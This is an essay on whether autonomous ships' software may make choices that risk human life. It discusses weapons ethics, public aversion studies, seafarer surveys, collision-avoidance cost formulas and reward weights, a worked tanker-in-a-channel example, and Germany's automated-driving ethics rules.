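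Such a program probably wouldn't satisfy the right-reasons objection, because it would store a proposition about a drowning person without caring about the person. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further, at least for military robots, by requiring them to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. The moral judge's feedback is a simple version of this. But it's doubtful that responding to blame would amount to having reasons in the sense the objection requires, and better engineering may not settle the question.

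Another example from Dargasz shows how far the approach is from He's principle. A robot that has learned to put rescue first may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, and Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would see it as a reason not to use such robots where they could face that choice.

### The comparison with autonomous weapons

Much of this debate comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. He's wording resembles a campaign statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines", which Bigman and Gray quote at the start of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. The statement rests on the idea that a device should not weigh human lives.

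The idea that AI must not be given such choices has proved hard to justify even for weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter to soldiers whether a machine or a human kills them. They seek an explanation in what combatants owe one another, arguing that soldiers accept that other human soldiers may target them but have not given machines the same permission. *Robots and Respect* concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something about it is ethically wrong.

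The objection is weaker for ships than for weapons, for two reasons. First, a weapon needs a target to do its job, but a cargo ship would deliver its cargo just as well, or better, if the small boat weren't in the channel. The ship's software may foresee that people will be hurt, but hurting them is never how it achieves its task. Second, an argument that rests on a bargain among soldiers doesn't automatically apply at sea, because that bargain doesn't bind fishing crews.

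The other difference matters more in practice. A weapon can almost always hold its fire, so a ban on machines deciding to kill is easy to obey, though obeying it may put an army at a disadvantage. The ship has no equivalent option, because its momentum keeps it moving even if the AI refuses to decide.

The comparison has more force in He's first case, where the ship must hit one of two vessels. Choosing between them is uncomfortably close to selecting a target. Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, notes the same overlap between killer robots and self-driving cars. Opponents warn that the cars' algorithms will "calculatedly sacrifice some people to save others", while supporters of both technologies point to the lives they could save. But a master who steers away from twelve people and towards two has also calculated. Anyone who objects to the calculation itself would have to object to the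 master's too, and few people would.

The weapons literature also contains an argument for uncrewed machines. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) recounts how Bradley Strawser, who later co-wrote the right-reasons objection, defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk. He argued that in a just war, a drone is one more weapon that moves soldiers further from danger, like the spear and the tank. Uncrewed ships likewise spare sailors from storms and engine-room fires. That is a good reason to take people off ships where possible, but it has no bearing on how a ship should treat people on other vessels.

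### Danaher on handing over tragic choices

The argument so far depends on the assumption that it is better for people to keep such choices for themselves. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that this is sometimes false. He discusses tragic choices, in which meeting one obligation leaves another unmet. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Even if she has an excellent reason for her choice, she may go on feeling that she failed the other patient.

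Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compares moral conflicts to conflicts between desires. If I want to visit both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, I may still want to visit New York. Conflicts between beliefs are different, because if I believe I married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, the false belief disappears. Following Lisa Tessman, Danaher adds that people are unique and that values such as freedom and equality have no common scale, so choosing one never fully makes up for losing the other. He accepts that philosophers dispute this, but thinks it may be enough that people experience their choices this way.

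He describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Handing it over is often sensible. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field fairly may ask an arbitrator to do it. But the burden then falls on whoever takes it on, and it can be heavy. Social media moderators, for example, watch traumatic material so that others don't have to. People who always hand over their choices may also lose the ability to make them.

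Danaher argues that responsibility gaps, cases in which no person can fairly answer for a harm, are sometimes worth having because a machine could take over the choice and suffer nothing. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell had already argued for closing accountability gaps, including those around autonomous weapons. She was delighted to have her assumptions challenged, but noted that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability. A shipowner could still have to pay compensation even if nobody deserved blame.

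There is something humane in sparing people these choices. A pilot who has two minutes to act in fog, and then learns that three people have died, may be troubled by it for life. Purves and colleagues also noted that a machine can't suffer from a hard choice, but they denied that this alone makes it the better decision-maker.

However, the relief may be smaller than it looks. If engineers decide beforehand that the ship should run aground to spare a boat, they have made the tragic choice for every ship that carries the software, and the burden has moved from the crew to them. Danaher accepts that some systems could make the burden of tragic choices worse, and calls this a "meta-tragedy" of design. The burden disappears only if the software settles something that no person has settled. If two boats seem alike in every respect, the engineers could have the software choose at random, as Danaher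 says a person might toss a coin. Nobody would then have picked the victims, but the engineers would still have decided to leave the choice to chance.

### Experiments on aversion to machines making moral decisions

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. The psychologists Bigman and Gray tested this in nine studies published in 2018, recruiting participants from the United States and Canada on an online platform. In most studies, each participant read that either a human or a machine would make a decision, then rated three statements, such as that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide. The average rating gave a score from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

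| Decision | People recruited | Score for the human | Score for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions in a car | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for a prisoner | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike, with neutral descriptions | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 |
| Missile strike, with a good or a bad result | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
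| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The first version of the missile study described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have produced the result by itself. In a replication without those descriptions, the gap shrank only slightly, from 1.28 points to 1.12. The aversion also persisted when the outcome was good, so people weren't simply assuming that a machine would do worse.

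Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to how people see machines. Participants rated machines lower than humans on the ability to think and plan, and far lower on the ability to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap, but that does not prove they caused it. When the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim emotions, people rated it as more capable of feeling, but its approval score was 2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat-voiced version, a difference that could easily be chance.

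People accepted a machine more readily when its role was limited. Out of 100 people choosing who should decide about the surgery, 4 picked the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. More people also chose the computer when they could see that it had a better record. Only 7 percent chose it when it and the doctor both had a 75 percent success rate, but about 72 percent did when its rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75. But in a separate test, where each participant rated only one decision-maker, the computer with a 95 percent record scored 2.63, lower than the 2.94 for a doctor with an average record.

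The car study is the closest match for ships. The program's score of 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so people were close to neutral about it. The large gap comes mainly from their high approval of human drivers. The surgery choices suggest that many people would let the machine decide if it clearly saved more lives. Bigman and Gray point to a similar finding from another group. They also acknowledge that the aversion may extend to machine decisions in general, since they didn't test decisions without a moral side, and that people elsewhere, such as in Japan, might respond differently. A replication by other researchers with people who work at sea would be more useful than another online sample.

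Even if many studies confirmed that people dislike machines making such choices, that wouldn't show that it is wrong to let machines make them. It would give governments a reason to expect public anger after a death, and possibly a reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

### Why seafarers distrust autonomous ships

Seafarers are sceptical too, but mostly on other grounds. *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, in Norwegian SciTech News, reports on a 2023 survey of bridge officers, from which the researcher Asbjørn Lein Aalberg analysed the answers of 1,789 Norwegian and 227 international officers. They trusted their autopilots, which they can switch off, but doubted that autonomous ships would make shipping safer. The officers who took the most pride in their profession had the least confidence, and the younger ones among them had even less.

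In a later study, Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted written comments from 1,009 captains and mates into 12 concerns. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, the officers wanted reliable equipment, backup systems and enough crew. They asked who would evacuate the passengers and how a ship would cope with a total power failure. One didn't want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it didn't follow the bad-weather route. Many feared losing their own skills through lack of use.

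Almost all of these concerns are about whether the ship will work, and years of safe operation could answer most of them. A good safety record would not answer the aversion that Bigman and Gray found, which remained even when the child recovered. Moral discomfort is therefore poor evidence that the ships are unsafe, and a survey of worried captains does little to show that machines must not make moral choices.

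The two do overlap at one point. Aalberg also interviewed 31 seafarers on highly automated passenger ferries, who doubted that a machine could show real seamanship or exercise professional discretion in traffic. They seem to have meant skilled judgement in general, including moral judgement. Aalberg warns that some opinions may rest on rumour because so few autonomous ships exist, but the ferry crews were talking about equipment they used every day.

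### Two readings of "choices that could harm human life"

Read broadly, the phrase "choices that could harm human life" covers any action that carries some risk to life. Read narrowly, it covers only discretion over who is harmed. Discretion here means the freedom to decide questions that no prior human instruction has settled, such as whether the harm should fall on people or on the cargo and the coast.

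The argument seems stronger than it is because its premises are plausible on different readings of "such choices". The third premise, that an autonomous ship will meet such choices, is true on the broad reading, since every turn carries some risk. But on that reading the second premise would rule out all steering by software, along with the autopilots that seafarers already trust. The second premise is much more plausible on the narrow reading, and the objections about judgement and reasons give it some support, but the choices it then covers are rare.

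He's use of the word "could" suggests the broad reading, but the examples suggest the narrow one. In one, the ship must decide which of two vessels is harmed, and in the other it must decide between harm to a boat's crew and damage from a grounding. The narrow reading is more charitable, and it is the only one a working ship could follow.

The narrow reading does forbid something, because a machine can have discretion even if it has no values of its own. Blog of the APA argues that the robots of the near future won't be morally autonomous, since they can't choose their own principles and inherit their goals from us. That is probably right, but inheriting a goal doesn't settle every question about how to pursue it. Suppose engineers train a program to avoid collisions, and one night the ship it steers has two boats close ahead and no way past either. The program turns left because of a pattern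 in its training data that nobody ever examined. No person has decided which boat to hit, so the program has exercised discretion.

Now suppose the company has already considered this case and instructed the ship to hold its heading and put the engine full astern. The instruction may be bad, and people may die because of it, but the software has not chosen who dies. On the narrow reading, the principle permits this second ship but not the first, even if both hit the same boat.

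## Why every avoidance manoeuvre trades risks

The broad reading of He's principle would forbid software from doing anything on a ship under way, because every action carries some risk to life. The ship's speed, its passing distances and when it turns all affect how risk is divided among the ship, other vessels and the shore, long before anyone faces a dilemma.

In the earlier example of the northbound cargo ship and the coaster, suppose a shoal lies one mile to the right of the cargo ship's track. If the ship turns 30 degrees to the right at once, it will be about 1.6 miles to the right of its track by the time it would pass the coaster 1.6 miles off, so it will hit the shoal first. A 15-degree turn keeps it within about 0.9 miles of the track, just clear of the shoal, but halves the passing distance to 0.8 miles. The larger turn reduces the risk to the coaster's crew but increases the risk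 to the ship and the coast, and the smaller one does the opposite.

The ship could also halve its speed to 6 knots. If we ignore the time it takes to slow down, it would then pass about 1.7 miles from the coaster without leaving its track. But it would arrive later, steer less well in a current and get in the way of any vessel close behind.

Choosing when to turn involves a similar trade. If the ship turns early, it has room to correct a mistake, but there is less information about what the coaster intends. Rule 8 calls for action in ample time, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty to accept.

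Even a small bias in these trades adds up when many ships run the same program. Suppose the program keeps slightly further from tankers than from small boats, because hitting a tanker would do more damage to the ship's own hull. The difference is negligible on one passage, but over a hundred thousand passages it could reduce hull damage while killing more fishermen.

### How a planner chooses a manoeuvre

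Model predictive control is a way of steering a machine by repeated simulation. A computer predicts what would happen under various commands, carries out the best one for a few seconds, and starts again with fresh measurements. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016), in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, applied this method to ships. Their planner works in five steps:

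1. It predicts where each nearby vessel will go, normally in a straight line at its present speed.
2. It lists the possible manoeuvres. There are 13 course options, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in steps of 15, and four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. Together they make 52 manoeuvres, one of which is to carry on as planned.
3. It simulates the ship's path under each manoeuvre, allowing for wind, current and the slow response of the rudder and engine.
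4. It scores each path for collision risk, grounding risk, rule breaches and departure from the planned course and speed.
5. It sends the manoeuvre with the lowest score to the autopilot, and repeats the whole process, for example every five seconds.

Because the list is short, the computer can evaluate every manoeuvre on it and is certain to find the one that scores best. Allowing one change of manoeuvre along the way would lengthen the list to 2,704 entries.

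*Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*, a companion paper by Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez, uses "scenario" to mean a possible future, such as one in which another vessel turns right. The planner can test each manoeuvre against several scenarios and rate it by the worst one. In one simulation of crossing traffic in the first paper, the researchers added scenarios in which the other vessels were 1 metre per second faster or slower than expected, or 3 degrees off course. With these added, the ship stopped and waited for the other vessels to pass.

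The planner is ten years old, but Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) still used it in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, a study with experienced officers, partly because it is prominent in maritime applications.

### The cost formula

For each manoeuvre, the planner calculates a hazard H:

H = maxᵢ maxₜ [ Cᵢ(t) · Rᵢ(t) + κᵢ · μᵢ(t) ] + f + g

The collision cost C, the risk factor R and the penalty f have formulas of their own:

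Cᵢ(t) = Kᵢ · |**v**₀ − **v**ᵢ|²

Rᵢ(t) = (1 / |t − t₀|^p) · (dₛ / dᵢ(t))^q if dᵢ(t) ≤ dₛ, and 0 otherwise

f = kₚ(1 − P) + kᵪχ² + Δₚ(P − P′) + Δᵪ(χ − χ′)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | A nearby vessel or other obstacle |
| t, t₀ | A moment in the predicted future; the present |
| Kᵢ | Weight for hitting obstacle i |
| **v**₀, **v**ᵢ | Velocities of the ship and the obstacle |
| dᵢ, dₛ | Predicted distance to the obstacle; the safe distance chosen for it |
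| p, q | Exponents, typically 1 and 4 |
| μᵢ | 1 if the manoeuvre would break Rule 14 (head-on meetings) or Rule 15 (crossings), otherwise 0 |
| κᵢ | Weight for breaking those rules |
| P, P′ | Engine command, from 1 (normal speed) to −1 (full reverse); the previous command |
| χ, χ′ | Change of course; the previous change |
| kₚ, kᵪ | Weights for losing speed and for leaving the planned course |
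| Δₚ, Δᵪ | Penalties for departing from the previous commands |
| g | Penalty for the danger of grounding |

An obstacle that stays outside the safe distance adds no collision risk. Inside it, halving the distance multiplies the risk factor R by 16 when q is 4. When p is 1, a danger one minute ahead counts twice as much as the same danger two minutes ahead. R isn't a probability, although *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc* (2020) later added an estimate of collision probability to the method.

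The collision cost C grows with the square of the relative speed, as the energy of an impact does. The cargo ship and the coaster have a relative speed of 15 knots. If the cargo ship slows from 12 knots to 6, their relative speed drops to 10.8 knots and C falls by almost half.

### Where the formula ranks one harm against another

Somebody has to choose the sizes of Kᵢ, κᵢ, kₚ, kᵪ and g, because the formula doesn't fix them. Together they determine how much danger to a boat justifies a delay, a rule breach or a chance of running aground.

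Johansen and colleagues suggest that Kᵢ may depend on an obstacle's type and size, and on whether the ship has a duty to keep out of its way. A designer who followed the last suggestion could give less protection to a boat whose crew ought to have moved. Some people would think that fair, but others would see it as punishing a fisherman, possibly with death, for not knowing Rule 9.

The formula also has no term for the number of people aboard, and it counts only the worst obstacle at its worst moment instead of adding the obstacles up. Suppose one manoeuvre endangers one boat with a score of 10, and another endangers two boats with a score of 9 each. Other things being equal, the planner picks the second, though it puts two crews in danger. This may make little difference in open water, where the aim is to keep clear of everybody, but it matters a lot when the ship can't keep clear of everybody.

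The weight given to speed affects people as well as schedules. In one simulation, several vessels moved into the ship's path, and it turned sharply left instead of stopping because the researchers had tuned it to keep cruising speed where possible. In another, the turn it needed was so large that it slowed and eventually stopped. With other values of kₚ and kᵪ, the ship might have behaved differently in both simulations.

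For He's narrow channel, the most important number is the grounding penalty, g, but the paper gives no value for it. It says only that designers should base g on electronic charts and possibly on the ship's sensors, and it leaves narrow channels for later work. So for the case that divided the seafarers, the paper doesn't set the balance between Kᵢ and g that would decide whether a tanker stays in the channel or leaves it.

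Johansen and colleagues treated dangers as penalties rather than absolute limits so that the planner can still choose the best manoeuvre when a collision seems unavoidable. The planner therefore uses the same calculation when harm is unavoidable as it does in an ordinary crossing. It has no separate step for choosing whom to harm, so a designer can't simply remove that choice and keep the navigation.

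Absolute limits can still leave a choice between risks. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) treats shallow water as a boundary that no acceptable path may cross, and its simulated ships avoided both the shallows and one another. Such a boundary doesn't have to be weighed against other risks, but if every path crosses some boundary, the software needs another rule for deciding which one to cross.

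The 2016 paper says that tuning these numbers involves "ethical and legal aspects beyond COLREGS", and the companion paper says those aspects are outside its scope. That is reasonable for two engineering papers, but whoever installs the planner on a ship still has to choose the numbers.

Experienced officers may not accept the planner's choice. Jose and colleagues showed four of them videos of simulated encounters, along with the planner's proposed manoeuvre and a short explanation. The explanation named the term on which the proposal most improved on an alternative, such as the distance at closest approach. When two vessels were approaching head-on, three of the four officers declined the manoeuvre. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. They apparently gave κ less weight than the planner did, at least when they could reach an agreement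 by radio. With only four officers and a simulated 8-metre boat, the study can't show whether the officers or the planner chose better.

### A planner that grades severity

In a more recent design, the ranking is much easier to see. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, use a Bayesian belief network, a model that links causes to effects by probabilities. For points along each possible route, the network estimates how likely a collision or grounding is and how bad it would be. The planner converts the severity into a number:

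| Severity | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | No accident, or light contact without damage |
| Marginal | 4 | Cosmetic damage |
| Moderate | 16 | Damage to hull, propeller or rudder; at most minor injuries |
| Critical | 64 | Hull breach, loss of propulsion, serious injuries or a small fuel spill |
| Catastrophic | 256 | Loss of life, total loss of the vessel or a large oil spill |

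For each type of accident, it multiplies the probability of each level by that level's weight, adds the results and divides by 256 to get a risk index between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the index for collision and r₂ the index for grounding, the combined index is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). The planner then looks for a route that is short, fairly straight and low in risk, and rejects any route where the index exceeds 0.15 at a point it checks.

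The study's settings imply how much extra distance a given reduction in risk justifies. Each metre of route carries a penalty of 0.1 for its length, plus 90 times the risk index there. Lowering the index by 0.01 over 100 metres would therefore justify a detour of 900 metres, if the detour were free of risk and needed no extra turns. A shipping company might be less willing than a fishing crew to accept such a long detour.

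The table also contains moral judgements that many people would dispute. A death counts the same as a large oil spill, the loss of the ship or four hull breaches. Three deaths count no more than one, because the level depends on the worst outcome for people, the environment or the vessel.

Gezer and colleagues don't claim to have settled these questions. They used the same weights for collisions and groundings for simplicity, though their method allows separate scales for people, the environment and the vessel. They tested it only in a simulation of the harbour entrance at Kristiansund in Norway. They hadn't calibrated the network to accident data, so an index of 0.15 doesn't mean a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The planner also doesn't account for the COLREGs, so it might pass another vessel on the forbidden side. Even so, critics can point to the number 256 and argue for a different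 one.

### The same weights in a learned system

That is harder with software that learns. In reinforcement learning, designers write their priorities into the reward, a numerical score. The reward in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) is the sum of seven parts, including rewards for progress and for reaching the goal, and penalties for control effort, breaking the COLREGs and entering another vessel's protected zone. The 2016 formula has much the same parts. Because the program learns from the total, enough progress can in principle make up for a rule breach.

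Some of the numbers look odd as measures of what matters at sea. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for training and comparing navigation programs, the standard reward gives 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for leaving the area, but only 20 for each ten-second step of a collision. The collision penalty could add up over several steps, and the program also loses points for coming too close to other vessels.

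Other designs penalise different accidents equally. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) deducts one point for either a collision or crossing the boundary of navigable water. The planner in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), which simulates possible paths instead of learning from a reward, applies the same constant penalty for hitting another vessel as for hitting a fixed obstacle.

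The researchers presumably chose these numbers to make the programs work, not to express the value of a life. In a simulation, a program that avoids every collision behaves well whatever the penalty is. The number starts to matter when the program can't avoid them all, and by then it may have learned to treat hitting a fishing boat and hitting a mudbank as equally bad.

The weights are also harder to find after training. An investigator can read Kᵢ and g in the 2016 planner and recalculate what the ship would have done with other values. A trained program contains thousands or millions of numbers, and none of them is the weight given to a collision. The designers' files still contain the reward, but the program may not follow it closely in situations that were rare in training, and changing the reward usually means retraining the program.

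### A numerical example in a channel

All the numbers in this example are invented. A loaded tanker is following a narrow channel, and a small boat with three people aboard lies near its path. If the tanker keeps its course, it has a 2 percent chance of hitting the boat, and a collision would give each of the three people a 30 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.018.

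If the tanker leaves the channel, it will miss the boat but has a 25 percent chance of running aground. A grounding would carry a 1 percent chance of killing one crew member and a 20 percent chance of a large oil spill. The expected number of deaths is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and the chance of a spill is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

Leaving the channel thus prevents 0.0155 expected deaths but adds a 5 percent chance of a spill. Comparing the two requires calculating expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) presents this sum as a basic way for an automated car to compare paths. Goodall considers estimating the probabilities the hardest part technically, and putting death, injury and property damage on one scale the hardest part morally.

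Let s be the severity of a spill, measured in deaths. Ignoring damage to the ship, the expected harm is 0.018 for holding on and 0.0025 + 0.05s for leaving the channel. These are equal when s is 0.31, so the tanker should leave if a spill is less bad than about a third of a death and hold on if it is worse.

The next table varies the chance of hitting the boat and keeps everything else the same.

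| Chance of hitting the boat | Expected deaths from holding on | Better choice if a spill counts for nothing | If it counts as 0.1 deaths | If it counts as 1 death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0018 | Hold on | Hold on | Hold on |
| 0.5% | 0.0045 | Leave | Hold on | Hold on |
| 2% | 0.018 | Leave | Leave | Hold on |
| 10% | 0.09 | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Even strong disagreement about how much an oil spill matters affects the choice of manoeuvre only in the rows between the top and bottom. The column that gives a spill no weight also shows the choice under strict priority, the rule that any difference in risk to life outweighs any amount of other damage.

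The chance of grounding matters just as much. If it is 5 percent instead of 25, and the chance of hitting the boat is 2 percent, leaving causes less expected harm unless a spill is worse than 1.75 deaths. Better charts could therefore change the decision even if nobody's values changed. The number of people in the boat could also change it. With twelve aboard, holding on would mean 0.072 expected deaths, and the tanker should leave even if a spill is as bad as a death.

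The severity weights that Gezer and colleagues used favour holding on, whereas a simple count of deaths favours leaving the channel. Holding on carries about a 1.3 percent chance that at least one person in the boat dies, if the deaths are independent. Leaving carries about a 5.2 percent chance of a death or a large spill. Both outcomes have the top weight of 256, so the weighted risk is lower for holding on.

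The tanker may have a third option, which is to slow down. Suppose this leaves the chance of hitting the boat at 2 percent but cuts each person's chance of dying if it is hit from 30 percent to 10. Suppose also that the tanker steers less well at low speed, which brings a 2 percent chance of grounding. The expected harm is then 0.0062 + 0.004s, which is lower than for either of the other choices whenever s is between about 0.08 and 2.95. Someone who thinks a spill is a tenth as bad as a death and someone who thinks it is twice as bad could therefore both accept slowing down. That may be why so many of He's respondents mentioned it.

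### Risk ethics and dilemma ethics

Philosophers who write about driverless cars disagree about whether examples like this one, where every option carries a small probability of harm, should replace the famous dilemmas based on the trolley problem. In that problem, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where it will kill five people or steer onto one where it will kill one. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes trolley cases as choices between two actions with known consequences, where the affected people's interests conflict.

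Outcomes are less certain in real crashes, where a car can only estimate them. Goodall imagines an oncoming bus swerving into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past might avoid a crash if the bus swerves back, but it will probably cause a worse one.

Nyholm and Smids, whom Keeling quotes, go further, arguing that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. On their view, a trolley case leaves out the uncertainty that makes decisions in a real crash hard. It also leaves out who caused the danger and whether anyone has a special duty to someone involved, such as a manufacturer's duty to its passengers.

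Himmelreich doubts that cars will face trolley cases. According to Keeling, he argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can probably avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out.

This argument is weaker for ships. A loaded tanker can be unable to stop in time even when it is moving slowly enough for its software to compare hundreds of manoeuvres. The *Bow Fortune*'s pilot had about two minutes, far longer than a driver would have. But he spent them guessing what the trawler would do, so the case also supports the critics' view that uncertainty is the main difficulty.

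Keeling replies that dilemmas can be useful even if they never happen. The ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave, even though no real gas consists of particles without size. Similarly, a simplified case can show which features of an action matter morally. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or drive into the motorcyclist and save everyone else. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling finds that too demanding, and concludes that causing a death must differ morally from allowing one.

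In a similar case at sea, a barge with one person aboard has broken loose and is drifting towards a crowded ferry, and an autonomous ship could ram the barge and push it clear. A planner that minimised expected deaths, including those on the ferry, would ram the barge. Few people would want a cargo ship to do that on its own initiative. The 2016 formula wouldn't produce this result because it covers only the ship's own collisions and groundings, and that restriction is also a moral choice.

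Keeling replies to Nyholm and Smids that we can use trolley cases to work out what to value, and the theory of risk to decide how to act when we're uncertain of getting it. We can't calculate expected harm before deciding what counts as harm. This seems right, but dilemmas alone don't give a designer enough information. If people had to choose between one certain death and one certain oil spill, most would probably save the person, which implies that s is less than 1. But in the channel example the better choice changes at s = 0.31, so the designer still wouldn't know whether the tanker should leave.

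Keeling also shares the critics' doubts about using dilemmas directly as instructions for a crash, as some philosophers have proposed. Leben's algorithm, for instance, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling doubts that a car would have data on those chances or even on how many people were involved, and a ship facing a wooden boat at night would often have less. He would prefer that engineers, philosophers and others with a stake in the result use the lessons of such cases during design.

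Treating the choice as a dilemma or adding up the expected harm doesn't show whether a risk is fair. The tanker's owner gains from a fast passage, while the three people in the boat gain nothing and would bear most of the danger if the tanker stayed on course. Leaving the channel shifts much of the possible loss to the owner and coastal residents. Someone could reasonably prefer leaving the channel even if the expected harm were slightly higher, because the tanker brought the danger there.

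### What the broad reading would forbid

A rule against AI making any choice that could harm human life would bar the 2016 planner, even in open water, because all 52 of its manoeuvres carry some risk, including carrying on as planned. Stopping the ship would not satisfy the rule either. In one simulation with a side wind and traffic on both sides, the planner no longer treated stopping as safe once it accounted for drift.

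Goodall makes a similar point about Asimov's First Law. A driverless car that followed it literally might not shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring someone. For the same reason, a ship that followed the broad reading would never leave the quay.

Conventional ships would lose their autopilots as well. According to Johansen and colleagues, an ordinary autopilot controls a ship's propulsion and steering, and typically holds a set speed and follows a course or a path between waypoints. It repeatedly adjusts the rudder without anyone's approval, and any adjustment could put the ship on course for a boat that nobody has noticed.

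Exempting autopilots from the principle because they aren't AI, or aren't clever enough software, would allow a device that can't detect a boat and forbid one that can detect it and turn away. If the aim is to protect human life, the principle should favour the second device. People may accept autopilots mainly because an officer can overrule them, but that is a reason to supervise software, not to ban every risky choice it makes.

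Refusing to automate also leaves people at risk. According to European Maritime Safety Agency figures cited by Gezer and colleagues, 54.2 percent of the accidents investigated in the EU and the wider European Economic Area between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action as an accident event. If software could have prevented some of them, banning it would leave crews, and the people in the boats their ships hit, in more danger than necessary.

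The figure doesn't show how many accidents software would prevent. A human action can be one cause among several, and the statistic leaves out the accidents that people averted. Software could also make mistakes that officers don't. Gezer and colleagues add that an accident may have worse consequences on a ship with no crew, because nobody is aboard to contain the damage. That is a reason to keep people aboard, but it doesn't count against software that helps them steer.

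It will take a long time to find out which effect is larger. Goodall reports a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99 percent confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. That is about 4.6 times the average distance between fatal crashes in his American figures. If conventional ships had one fatal collision in every 1,000 years of sailing, to take another invented number, a fleet of 100 autonomous ships would have to sail for about 46 years without one to meet the same standard. For most of that time, a government would have to decide whether to allow the software without knowing whether a ban would prevent more deaths than it caused.

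## Settling priorities before the voyage

On the narrow reading of He's principle, software may steer a ship past other people as long as it never decides for itself who gets hurt. People could meet that condition by ranking the possible harms before the ship sails. For example, a company might program its tankers to run aground rather than hit an occupied boat.

This amounts to a rule against leaving the choice to the ship. Wherever two kinds of harm may conflict, a person must decide beforehand which one the ship should avoid. The instruction can be a list of priorities, a set of weights, or a default such as holding the heading and putting the engine full astern. The 2016 planner would satisfy the rule if somebody chose its weights for collision and grounding knowing what they meant for a boat's crew, but not if an engineer chose the same weights because they made the simulated ships behave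 well.

The rule covers values, but the software still has to estimate facts, such as whether an echo is a boat and which way the boat will turn. Those estimates can determine who gets hurt, just as a ranking of priorities can.

### Whose choice it is

Designers usually set the priorities first, sometimes without noticing, when they choose the numbers in a planner. The owner may then adjust them, perhaps giving more weight to speed because a customer pays for punctuality. A regulator can forbid some settings or prescribe one ranking for everybody. The ship's discretion covers whatever these people leave open.

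The owner seems the worst placed to set the priorities, because a fast passage benefits the owner at other people's risk. Designers understand the software best, but they have no authority to decide how much a coastline matters. A regulator can at least hear from fishing crews and coastal towns before deciding. Using one ranking of priorities for all ships would also let the crew of a small boat know what to expect.

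According to Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, the report of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving describes a similar shift on the roads, with accountability moving from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that make policy and legal decisions.

A ship's flag state approves it, and that state may be on the other side of the world from the boats the ship meets. Two tankers in the same channel could follow different rankings because they fly different flags. That is a good reason to settle the ranking at the IMO.

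### What Germany decided for driverless cars

Germany has written a partial ranking of harms into its road law. In 2016 the transport minister appointed an ethics commission that included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. Its fourteen members worked for ten months, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the result in 2017 as *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*.

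Under the commission's rules, as summarized by iMOVE Australia, protecting human life always has top priority, and a car should damage property before it injures people. When an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, told TUM that this is a matter of human dignity. For example, if a car must hit either a child or an older person, its program may not choose by age.

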